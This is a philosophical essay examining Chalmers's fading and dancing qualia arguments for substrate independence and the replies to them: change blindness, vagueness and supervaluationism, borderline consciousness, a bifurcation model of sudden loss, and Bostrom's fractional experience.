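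Schwitzgebel compares the case to a brain in a vat. Eyesight is normally good at detecting changes in the objects around us. But if scientists secretly removed someone's brain and sent it the same signals from a computer, she would still believe she was sitting at her desk. No one thinks it absurd that she would miss such an enormous change, because the scientists have arranged for her not to detect it. He says the switch similarly hides from introspection a change that introspection would ordinarily detect.

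A defender of Chalmers can object that people know their own experiences more directly than they know their desks. Chalmers himself thinks people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and he rejects the idea that this knowledge rests only on a reliable connection, as a thermometer's reading does. If he is right, Schwitzgebel's module leaves out an important part of self-knowledge.

Direct acquaintance would help Chalmers more in the fading argument than in the dancing one. In the dancing case, Bob might know by acquaintance what blue is like while he is experiencing it, and he might have known what red was like a second ago. But to notice the change he has to compare the two, and being acquainted with each in turn doesn't give him that comparison.

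Another view of introspection also helps explain Bob's mistake. Many philosophers think people find out about their experience mainly by attending to what it represents. Someone who tries to concentrate on her experience of the sky ends up attending to the sky's blueness. Mogensen points out, while discussing Joe, that if this is even roughly right, it would hardly be baffling for someone to miss a difference that didn't affect what his experience represented. Suppose both of Bob's experiences represent the apple as having the colour that ripe apples have. Attending carefully to the apple would then tell him the same thing before and after the flip. This explanation wouldn't help an opponent who thinks the felt quality of an experience just is what it represents, since she couldn't allow the quality to change while the representation stayed the same.

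The model also shows how strong a claim D10 is. If a large change in v must always affect Bob's judgement, then v can't change much while s stays the same. For a single subject, that is nearly the principle Chalmers wants to establish. His evidence is that people ordinarily notice large changes in their experience if they are paying attention. But in all those cases, the signals reaching the rest of the brain have changed too. The evidence therefore fits equally well with the weaker claim that people notice large changes provided that the signals also change. Someone who suspects that experience depends on what the brain is made of has no reason to drop that condition.

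### Changes that people miss

Psychologists have found that people miss surprisingly large changes in what they are looking at, a failure known as change blindness. In an experiment that Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998, a man with a map asked pedestrians on a university campus for directions. During each conversation, two people carrying a door walked between him and the pedestrian. Hidden by the door, the man changed places with one of the carriers, who continued the conversation. Only 7 of 15 pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else. Those who noticed were students of about the same age as the experimenters. When Simons and Levin repeated the experiment dressed as construction workers, only 4 of 12 students noticed the change.

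Schwitzgebel thinks results like these should make us less confident that a person must notice a dramatic change in experience. He allows that failing to notice the switch might be a more severe failure than these, and that inattention explains many ordinary cases. The conversation case is harder to dismiss, because the pedestrians were presumably paying some attention to the man they were helping.

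These experiments bear on D10 only if the pedestrians' experience changed in a way they missed. They may have been thinking about the route and never had a detailed experience of the man's face. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, raises the same question about a street scene on a computer screen. A car turns from red to green while the screen flickers, and the viewer doesn't notice. Either she missed a large change in her experience, or she wasn't experiencing the car's colour at all and her experience didn't change. Frankish uses change blindness to argue that people have false beliefs and expectations about their own experience.

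A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that people could have noticed the changes in these experiments. A viewer who is told to watch the red car will see it change, but telling Bob about the switch wouldn't help him notice it, however closely he attended to the apple. Chalmers claims only that an attentive subject is able to notice, so change blindness isn't a direct counterexample. Still, change blindness makes it somewhat less shocking to suppose that a sane adult could have a very different experience from one moment to the next and carry on talking.

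Gaps in consciousness aren't a counterexample either. Some researchers suspect that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with short gaps between them, like a film. Mogensen says we should expect people not to notice such gaps, since no one is conscious during them. Bob, by contrast, is conscious before and after the flip.

### Circuits that drift apart

In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides argues that Bob might notice something after all. If some brain processes are random, the neural circuit and its silicon copy could start in the same state, receive the same inputs and still end up in different states. Each would behave as a normal visual cortex might, but switching rapidly between them could produce a sequence that neither would have produced alone.

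Aides compares this to a computer program that makes animated art with some random variation. Two runs from the same starting point produce slightly different videos. Either would look fine by itself, but a video that alternated their frames might flicker visibly. Aides admits that the analogy isn't conclusive, since people already experience visual noise when they close their eyes and may not find a little more of it strange.

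This is an objection to D7, the claim that the flip produces no new judgement, and it doesn't establish whether an unnoticed change would be absurd. Chalmers can answer it by copying one circuit's state into the other just before a single flip. Also, if Bob noticed a flicker when someone switched between neurons and silicon, he wouldn't thereby have noticed red turning into blue. The states of two living circuits that both produced red could also drift apart, and switching between them could cause the same flicker.

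### Could it be happening now?

Chalmers also defends D10 by raising the worry that everyone's qualia may be dancing all the time. He argues that anyone who rejects D10 can't reply that we would notice. Evolution should keep a neuron's function fairly stable as its molecules change, but he sees no adaptive reason for its other properties to stay the same. He adds that if changes within neurons don't affect experience, there is no principled reason why changing from neurons to silicon should.

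A biological theorist can give a principled reason why experience survives ordinary turnover in the brain. She can say that experience depends on having the right kind of material, and that turnover replaces like with like, just as a river is still water after other water molecules have replaced all its original ones. A property also doesn't need to be useful to stay stable. Blood stays red even if the colour does nothing for us, because we need haemoglobin to carry oxygen and haemoglobin happens to be red. The biological basis of experience could be stable in the same way.

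Chalmers's argument has more force against someone who thinks that experience depends on the exact arrangement of a neuron's molecules, since that arrangement changes from moment to moment. But even she doesn't need D10 to reject constant dancing. Chalmers compares dancing qualia to the hypothesis that the world came into existence five minutes ago, with misleading memories. We reject that hypothesis because it is needlessly complicated and nothing supports it, even though we wouldn't have noticed if it were true. A person can reject constant dancing for the same reason, unless her own theory of experience predicts it.

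The philosopher Noa Latham argued that each of us can be sure that our experience hasn't changed radically in the last few moments. Chalmers disagreed in his reply, comparing this to trying to be sure that the world didn't begin a few moments ago. So he doesn't think introspection rules out recent dancing beyond all doubt. He needs only the weaker claim that we have good reason to believe it hasn't happened, which a biological theorist can accept.

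The argument therefore shows that denying D10 has unwelcome consequences, especially for someone with a very fine-grained theory of experience, but it gives the premise little independent support. Some people will find it intolerable that their colour experiences could be changing unnoticed now. They have a reason to accept D10 that doesn't depend on any view about silicon, so the argument doesn't beg the question. But the reason is weak, because disliking a possibility is not evidence against it.

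### Small changes and unattended ones

D10 concerns only large changes that the subject is attending to, so the argument can't exclude a very mild inversion. With 10 steps, the total difference can be as large as 10 barely noticeable units. If the surgeons replace only 5 percent of the brain at a time, to make sure that Bob remains the same person, they need 20 steps, and the difference can be as large as 20 units. So the safer Chalmers makes the assumption about identity, the less the argument excludes. He can avoid this trade-off if colour experience depends mainly on one small area, because the surgeons could then replace that area in a single step.

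Even then, the argument shows only that any differences between isomorphs' experiences are too small to notice, not that the experiences are identical. Chalmers's remark that it would be odd if only small inversions were possible isn't a strong reply, because a change of material often has slight effects elsewhere in nature. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, behaves like ordinary water in most ways but boils at about 101.4°C instead of 100°C. Red might similarly look slightly different to a silicon isomorph. Chalmers says he could accept this, since the differences would be too slight to be interesting.

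The other loophole is that the inversion might happen at the edge of Bob's visual field, where he isn't attending. Chalmers objects that the substrate would then affect experience outside the centre of attention but not within it, so the colour would have to flip back whenever Bob attended to it.

The oddity arises only for someone who already accepts D10. A biological theorist who rejects it can say that Bob's colours are inverted everywhere and that he doesn't notice at the centre either. For those who accept D10, an inversion could go unnoticed only where Bob wasn't attending. This loophole is small, because people can attend to something at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes, so someone could flip the switch while Bob was attending to any part of the scene.

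### Why Chalmers changed his ranking

In 1995, Chalmers thought dancing qualia were "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" than fading qualia. Joe, whose qualia fade, is merely out of touch with his experience, whereas Bob, whose qualia dance, fails to notice a sudden, striking change while he is watching. Mogensen reports that Chalmers later preferred the fading argument but doesn't give his reason. Chalmers states this preference in a footnote to *The Character of Consciousness* (2010).

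The objection about memory may be a good one against the dancing qualia argument. The flip seems striking to someone who imagines red and blue side by side, but Bob never experiences them that way. In the fading qualia argument, Joe's error doesn't depend on any comparison with the past, since he is wrong about the brightness of what he is experiencing now. That argument also doesn't require one person to survive a sudden replacement, because each system in the series could be a different individual.

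However, the fading argument has its own weaknesses. If Joe's present experience helps determine what he means by "vivid", he may be less mistaken than he seems, whereas Bob is wrong about the change in his experience either way. The fading argument also depends on the claim that experience would decline gradually, which the dancing argument against inverted qualia does not need.

Whatever his reason, the change of ranking affects how much Chalmers can prove. He still needs the dancing argument, and therefore D10, to show that Robot sees red where the spectator does, and not just that Robot experiences something.

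## Whether experience must either fade or stop at a point

Chalmers needs Joe because he sees only two ways for experience to end between the spectator and Robot. According to F4, it either fades through intermediate cases or vanishes at one small step, and F5 rules out sudden loss. A doubter who finds a third way, or who can accept sudden loss, doesn't have to say that any conscious subject is badly wrong about his experience. She could accept everything Chalmers says about judgement and introspection and still deny that Robot is conscious.

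### The objection to a sudden loss

Chalmers's main objection to a sudden loss of experience is that it would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. He says that in all known fundamental laws, one magnitude depends continuously on another, and that continuous dependencies can't combine to produce a discontinuous one. His evidence comes from physics, so a biological theorist has as much reason to accept it as anyone else, and F5 doesn't beg the question against her.

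However, the objection treats neurons and experience as two things that a law connects. A dualist can accept this, but many biological theorists think that an experience is a kind of neural activity, as water is H2O. On their view, no law connects the two, so there is no law that could be discontinuous. If loggers cut down a forest one tree at a time, eventually no forest is left, but this requires no discontinuity in the laws of physics. Chalmers set aside the dispute between physicalists and dualists at the start, but it affects how strong this objection is.

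It would also be odd to ask which tree turned a few scattered trees into a forest, because "forest" is a vague word and perhaps no single tree did.

### Neither fading nor a last step

Mogensen uses vagueness of this kind to avoid both of Chalmers's options. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The spectator's vivid experience of the game, E, is a large-scale pattern of brain activity, N, which ties together groups of neurons in many regions.
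2. Any experience that definitely differs from E is a definitely different pattern of brain activity.
3. Replacing neurons with chips leaves the overall pattern the same, so no system in the series has any pattern of brain activity other than N.
4. What counts as brain activity is vague. Partway along the series, it is indeterminate whether the mixture of cells and chips has brain activity at all.
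5. So it is indeterminate whether a system in the middle has E, and determinate that it has no other experience.

On this account, it is indeterminate whether Joe sees the uniforms as vividly as the spectator does or experiences nothing, but he definitely doesn't have a dimmer experience in between, such as seeing a tepid pink.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time, keeping the statue's shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else, because only the material has changed.

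Mogensen needs an account of how vague sentences can be true in order to say that no step is determinately the last. He uses supervaluationism, on which a vague word has many permissible precise readings. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither (a truth-value gap). One can also say that a sentence is truer the more readings make it true.

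Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that "brain activity" has just three permissible readings, which require at least 70, 50 or 30 percent of the active material to be neural. For six systems in the series, the sentence "this system has E" then comes out as follows:

| Neural material | 70% reading | 50% reading | 30% reading | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | True | True | True | 1 |
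| 80% | True | True | True | 1 |
| 60% | False | True | True | 2/3 |
| 40% | False | False | True | 1/3 |
| 20% | False | False | False | 0 |
| 0% | False | False | False | 0 |

The systems at 60 and 40 percent fall into the gap. The claim that experience stops between the systems at 80 and 60 percent is true only on the 70 percent reading. The same claim about any other pair of neighbouring systems is also true on one reading at most, so nobody can truly say of any step that experience stopped there. With many more readings and a step for every neuron, each such claim would be very nearly false.

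This is also consistent with F10, the premise that a rational, conscious subject can't be badly wrong about his experience. On any reading where Joe has brain activity, he has E and is right to judge that his experience is vivid. On the other readings he has no experience, so F10 doesn't apply to him. Mogensen can therefore accept F7, F8 and F10 and still deny that Robot is conscious.

Joe may still believe, wrongly, that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen isn't troubled by this, since anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already accepts that Robot would make a bigger mistake. Chalmers supports F10 with familiar cases of conscious beings, none of which is uncontroversially borderline.

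Mogensen acknowledges that supervaluationism has an awkward consequence. On every reading, some system is the last to have E, so the sentence "experience stops somewhere between two neighbours" is true, even though no sentence saying which two neighbours is true. A critic can also ask whether replacing one neuron changes Joe from definitely conscious to a borderline case. Supervaluationists usually answer that it is vague which readings are permissible, so this boundary is blurred too. Both problems arise for forests and heaps as much as for brains, so they count against the theory of vagueness more than against Mogensen's use of it.

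### Why the whole experience must go together

Suppose that, instead of replacing neurons at random, the surgeons first replace all and only the neurons that carry visual information. One might expect a biological theorist to say that Joe has now definitely lost his visual experience but still hears the crowd and feels his headache. He would be conscious, rational and certain that he could see, which would restore the absurd consequence that Chalmers's argument relies on.

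To prevent this, Mogensen relies on holism about experience. On this view, the sounds, colours and pains that someone experiences at a moment are conscious only because they belong to a single overall experience. If the overall experience is a pattern of brain activity, then its parts depend on the overall pattern in the same way. Joe's auditory neurons produce an experience of sound only if the overall pattern they contribute to is brain activity.

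Joe therefore can't lose only his sight. He has all of E, including the bright red, if the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it if the pattern doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has a headache.

This might seem to imply that people blinded by damage to the visual cortex don't lose their visual experience separately either. Mogensen replies that their brains settle into a different overall pattern, one without visual information. In Joe's case, visual information still contributes to the pattern, but through chips.

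In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply. The assumption has strange results. If visual neurons made up a fifth of Joe's brain, then on all three readings in the table he would still see vividly after surgeons had replaced every one of them. The biological theorist would have to say that silicon can play the visual cortex's part in producing an experience of red, provided that enough living tissue surrounds it. Further replacements could then make it indeterminate whether Joe's head hurts, even if the surgeons never touched a neuron involved in pain.

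Still, there are reasons to accept holism that don't depend on any claim about silicon. It would explain why a person's experiences at any one time seem unified, and it fits the global workspace theory, on which a perception becomes conscious when it is broadcast across the brain. Mogensen also points out that Chalmers himself accepts holism, with some caveats.

Chalmers could give up holism, but a leading reason for doing so is Lamme's theory, on which feedback within the visual areas is enough for visual experience. If local activity can be conscious by itself, people may well have experiences that they can't introspect, which makes F10 less secure. So evidence for Lamme's theory would undermine Mogensen's reply, but it would also weaken F10, the premise that the reply was meant to accommodate. Mogensen allows that there may be other ways to reject holism. He cites Geoffrey Lee, who argues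 against it without relying on a local theory and thinks that even the workspace theory is compatible with experiences built up from independent parts.

### If vague words have hidden boundaries

Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, called epistemicism, one particular tree did make the difference between a forest and no forest. Likewise, Joe has one particular neuron whose loss leaves him without brain activity. If E is a pattern of brain activity, his vivid experience stops with that loss, and F5 is false.

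Mogensen thinks an epistemicist can accept this. He gives the example of someone who writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil over and over, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence. The writing gets fainter, but as long as it forms a sentence, it still describes bright yellow socks.

In the same way, the neural activity that carries Joe's experience could degrade while what the experience represents stayed the same. He would see the uniforms as bright red until there was no longer enough brain activity to represent anything. Joe would not be out of touch with his experience, because people learn about their experiences mainly by attending to what those experiences represent, which in his case would not have changed.

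The example shows that a small change in a vehicle can remove all of its content without any jump in the laws of nature. It is less clear that the example makes the loss of an experience unmysterious. A pencil mark's meaning depends on readers and their conventions, so it isn't puzzling when a faint mark just fails to be a sentence, but a throbbing headache doesn't seem to depend on a reader.

Epistemicists also usually think that a word's boundary depends on how people use it. If speakers had used "brain" slightly more strictly, the boundary would have fallen at a different neuron, and it is hard to believe this would affect whether anyone's head hurt. The theorist can reply that usage doesn't affect what happens in Joe's head, only which of many very similar properties the word "experience" picks out. But then the last neuron hardly seems important. Schwitzgebel (2023) makes this point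 in *Borderline consciousness* by imagining a series of properties with slightly different thresholds, exactly one of which is consciousness. Either something crucial changes at that threshold, or we have no reason to care about that property rather than its neighbours.

### Could there be borderline experience?

Mogensen's main reply to Chalmers's dilemma fails if consciousness has no borderline cases. Each system in the series then definitely has some experience or definitely has none, so experience must either stop all at once or grow faint before the last of it disappears.

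Many people find it obvious that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of Michael Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* compares consciousness to a light. A dim light is still definitely a light, and it is hard to imagine one that is neither on nor off. This is a problem for Tye because a physical phenomenon ought to have borderline cases, and consciousness doesn't seem to have any.

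Being half awake definitely feels like something, so drowsiness isn't a borderline case of experience. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains blog, uses such cases to distinguish wakefulness, which comes in degrees, from felt experience, which on this view doesn't.

Simon (2017), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, offers an argument as well as an intuition:

1. For any borderline case of any predicate, there is a description that would show a sufficiently competent speaker why it is a borderline case.
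2. Zombies, which are physically like conscious beings but have no experience, are conceivable.
3. If zombies are conceivable, no description could show a competent speaker why a creature was a borderline case of consciousness.
4. So consciousness has no borderline cases.

If a man is borderline bald, a competent speaker can see why from an exact description of how much hair he has and where it grows. But no description of Joe's cells and chips, however full, explains why he should be a borderline case, because the speaker can conceive of a creature that fits the description and definitely feels nothing.

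Schwitzgebel's paper suggests a reply. He says that with the right theory of consciousness, he could characterise the borderline cases. Similarly, someone who knows the word "water" but no chemistry might not see why a certain mixture of molecules is a borderline case of water. If experience is brain activity, we may need to know this before we can see from a description of Joe's brain why he is borderline. Simon could answer that this knowledge must be part of understanding the word "conscious", but a biological theorist has no obvious reason to agree.

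Schwitzgebel also thinks people have trouble imagining borderline experience because they try to imagine what it would be like for a snail to be in such a state. If the state is borderline, there isn't determinately anything it is like to be in it, so anyone who succeeds in imagining an experience has imagined a definite one instead. Refusing to believe in borderline experience until one can imagine it this way is like refusing to believe in a borderline shade of green until somebody matches it to a sample that is definitely green.

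His positive case starts from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious from unconscious systems, or some systems are borderline cases. Most people reject the first two. A sharp line is hard to fit with the leading theories, because each bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information. It is also hard to fit with animals and infants, whose capacities show no gap where consciousness might suddenly begin. Mogensen likewise finds it incredible that evolution, working by small changes over billions of years, crossed a sharp boundary.

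Someone who thinks consciousness has a sharp boundary could say that only the faintest speck of experience appears there. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because having one penny is quite different from having no money but makes almost no practical difference. He doubts that any animal has so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a grey dot. Something simple enough to have only a speck of experience would have to be closer to a thermostat or an electron, and Schwitzgebel notes that such reasoning led Chalmers towards panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious.

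Mogensen says that assuming consciousness is sharp, meaning that it has no borderline cases, is "close to question-begging" against biological theories. Brain activity obviously has borderline cases, so anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity has good reason to think consciousness has them too. Mogensen's criticism would seem right if Chalmers simply asserted that experience must either fade or stop at a point, because that assertion would give proponents of biological theories nothing to weigh against their view.

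But the charge of begging the question goes too far if it covers every reason for sharpness. A premise doesn't beg the question merely because an opponent would deny it. The comparison with a light and Simon's argument about zombies don't depend on whether chips can support experience, so a biological theorist can find them plausible while doubting that chips can. Sharpness is also inconvenient for functionalists, because their theories have borderline cases too, so few people are likely to have accepted it because they already believed in substrate independence. It is a disputed premise with some independent support, and a doubter may reasonably find the case for borderline experience stronger.

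Mogensen is more convincing when he says that Chalmers could reject holism without begging the question. A biological theory doesn't imply holism, and Block, who favours such a theory, is sympathetic to Lamme's account, which fits holism poorly. Mogensen's reply assumes both vagueness and holism. A biological theorist needs little further argument for the vagueness, but she has to argue separately for the holism.

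### A cliff in the equations

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden loss of experience without appealing to vagueness. They grant that if continuous equations govern a system, small causes have small effects from moment to moment. But such a system spends most of its time near stable states, and a tiny change in the underlying conditions can eliminate a stable state.

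Their example, as Mogensen reports it, is an equation for the vividness of a person's experience, H:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

The left side is the rate at which vividness changes. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, presumably on a scale that allows negative values, and falls as chips replace them.

Vividness stays constant when the right side is zero. This happens when H = 0, which means no experience. To find any other constant values, divide by H and solve for H²:

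L + H² − H⁴ = 0, so H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

While L is between −1/4 and 0, this gives two positive values of H. The larger is stable, so vividness returns to it after a small disturbance, while the smaller is unstable. As L falls to −1/4, the square root shrinks to zero and the two values meet at H = √(1/2), or about 0.71. Below L = −1/4 the equation has no positive solution, so vividness can only fall to zero.

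| L | Stable positive vividness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.16 | 0.89 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 |
| Just above −0.25 | About 0.71 |
| Below −0.25 | None |

So removing a single neuron could push someone from a fairly vivid experience towards none. Chalmers can't object that this would need a discontinuous law, because the equation is continuous. The experience also wouldn't blink on and off as a surgeon swapped the neuron and its chip back and forth. Once H had reached zero, putting one neuron back would leave it there, because zero is also stable when L is slightly above −1/4.

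Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness follows an equation like this, and say only that we shouldn't assume otherwise. He adds that H passes through every value between 0.71 and zero rather than jumping, and that we can't tell from the equation whether this takes a short or a long time unless we know more about the units. Only the stability of certain values changes abruptly, and stability isn't a magnitude like vividness. Experience can't require a stable value of H either, because any value above zero already means that the person is experiencing something.

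A calculation supports his point about time. Suppose that losing the critical neuron takes L below −1/4 by only 10^-11, roughly one neuron's share of a brain. Near H = 0.71, vividness then falls extremely slowly, and getting past this region takes about

π / √(10^-11) ≈ 1,000,000

units of time. If the unit were a millisecond, the person would spend about a quarter of an hour near 0.71 before the rapid part of the fall. He would then pass through all the fainter experiences that Chalmers describes, while judging throughout that nothing had changed.

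The model also allows some stable fading before the cliff. Someone at L = −0.24 has lost almost a quarter of the vividness he had at L = 0 and could stay that way for years. This is milder than Joe's condition and so may be easier to accept, but by F7 he would still judge his experience to be as vivid as before.

At L = −0.16, vividness can remain at 0.89 or at zero, depending on whether L has previously fallen below −1/4 and risen again. Two people could then have the same neurons and chips doing the same things while only one of them was conscious, unless some other physical feature of their brains kept track of H. A biological theorist who thinks that experience depends on what living tissue is doing now would also have to say what that feature was.

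### Less of the same experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests another way for Joe's experience to decline without becoming dull. He argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one, because otherwise torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. Experience therefore has a quantity as well as a quality. A second brain in the same pain adds more pain, although the pain feels no worse to either subject.

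Bostrom then argues that this quantity needn't be a whole number. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind on unreliable parts, each of which gives the correct output only with a certain probability. On one occasion, every part happens to give the correct output. The computer has clearly run the program if its parts are almost perfectly reliable, but it has only imitated the program by chance if their outputs are random. He finds it implausible that experience stops at some exact level of reliability in between, so he proposes that its quantity declines smoothly as the parts become less reliable. Such a computer might produce 0.85 of an experience whose quality was entirely normal.

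If Joe's experience declined in this way, there would be less and less of it, but he would still see bright red at every stage and would be right to call the experience vivid. Bostrom concludes that this undercuts Chalmers's argument, though he doesn't claim that the invariance principle is false.

It is hard to say what 0.3 of a headache could be if it feels just like a whole one. Bostrom answers that there is less pain in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. Mogensen distinguishes this from his own proposal that it is less true that Joe is conscious at all. The sentence "someone is in pain" doesn't become truer when a second person gets a headache.

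Mogensen also asks what happens at the end of the series. If every reduction, including the last, preserves the quality of experience, then Robot is conscious. If the quality stays the same until the last step and then disappears, experience vanishes suddenly. Bostrom could reply that the final step removes only a tiny quantity of experience. This seems a fair answer to the worry about discontinuous laws, since the quantity shrinks smoothly to zero.

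A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom's reasons for believing in fractional experience don't apply to Joe. Bostrom assumes for the purposes of his argument that a suitable program on a digital computer would be conscious, and his cases of fractional experience involve parts that are unreliable or only partly separate. Joe's chips are as reliable as the neurons they replaced, and he has only one brain. On Bostrom's assumption, a silicon brain that ran the right program would have a whole experience. Someone who rejects that assumption can still use the idea that experience varies in quantity, but she needs her own reason to think that replacing half of a person's neurons would leave him with less experience of the same kind.
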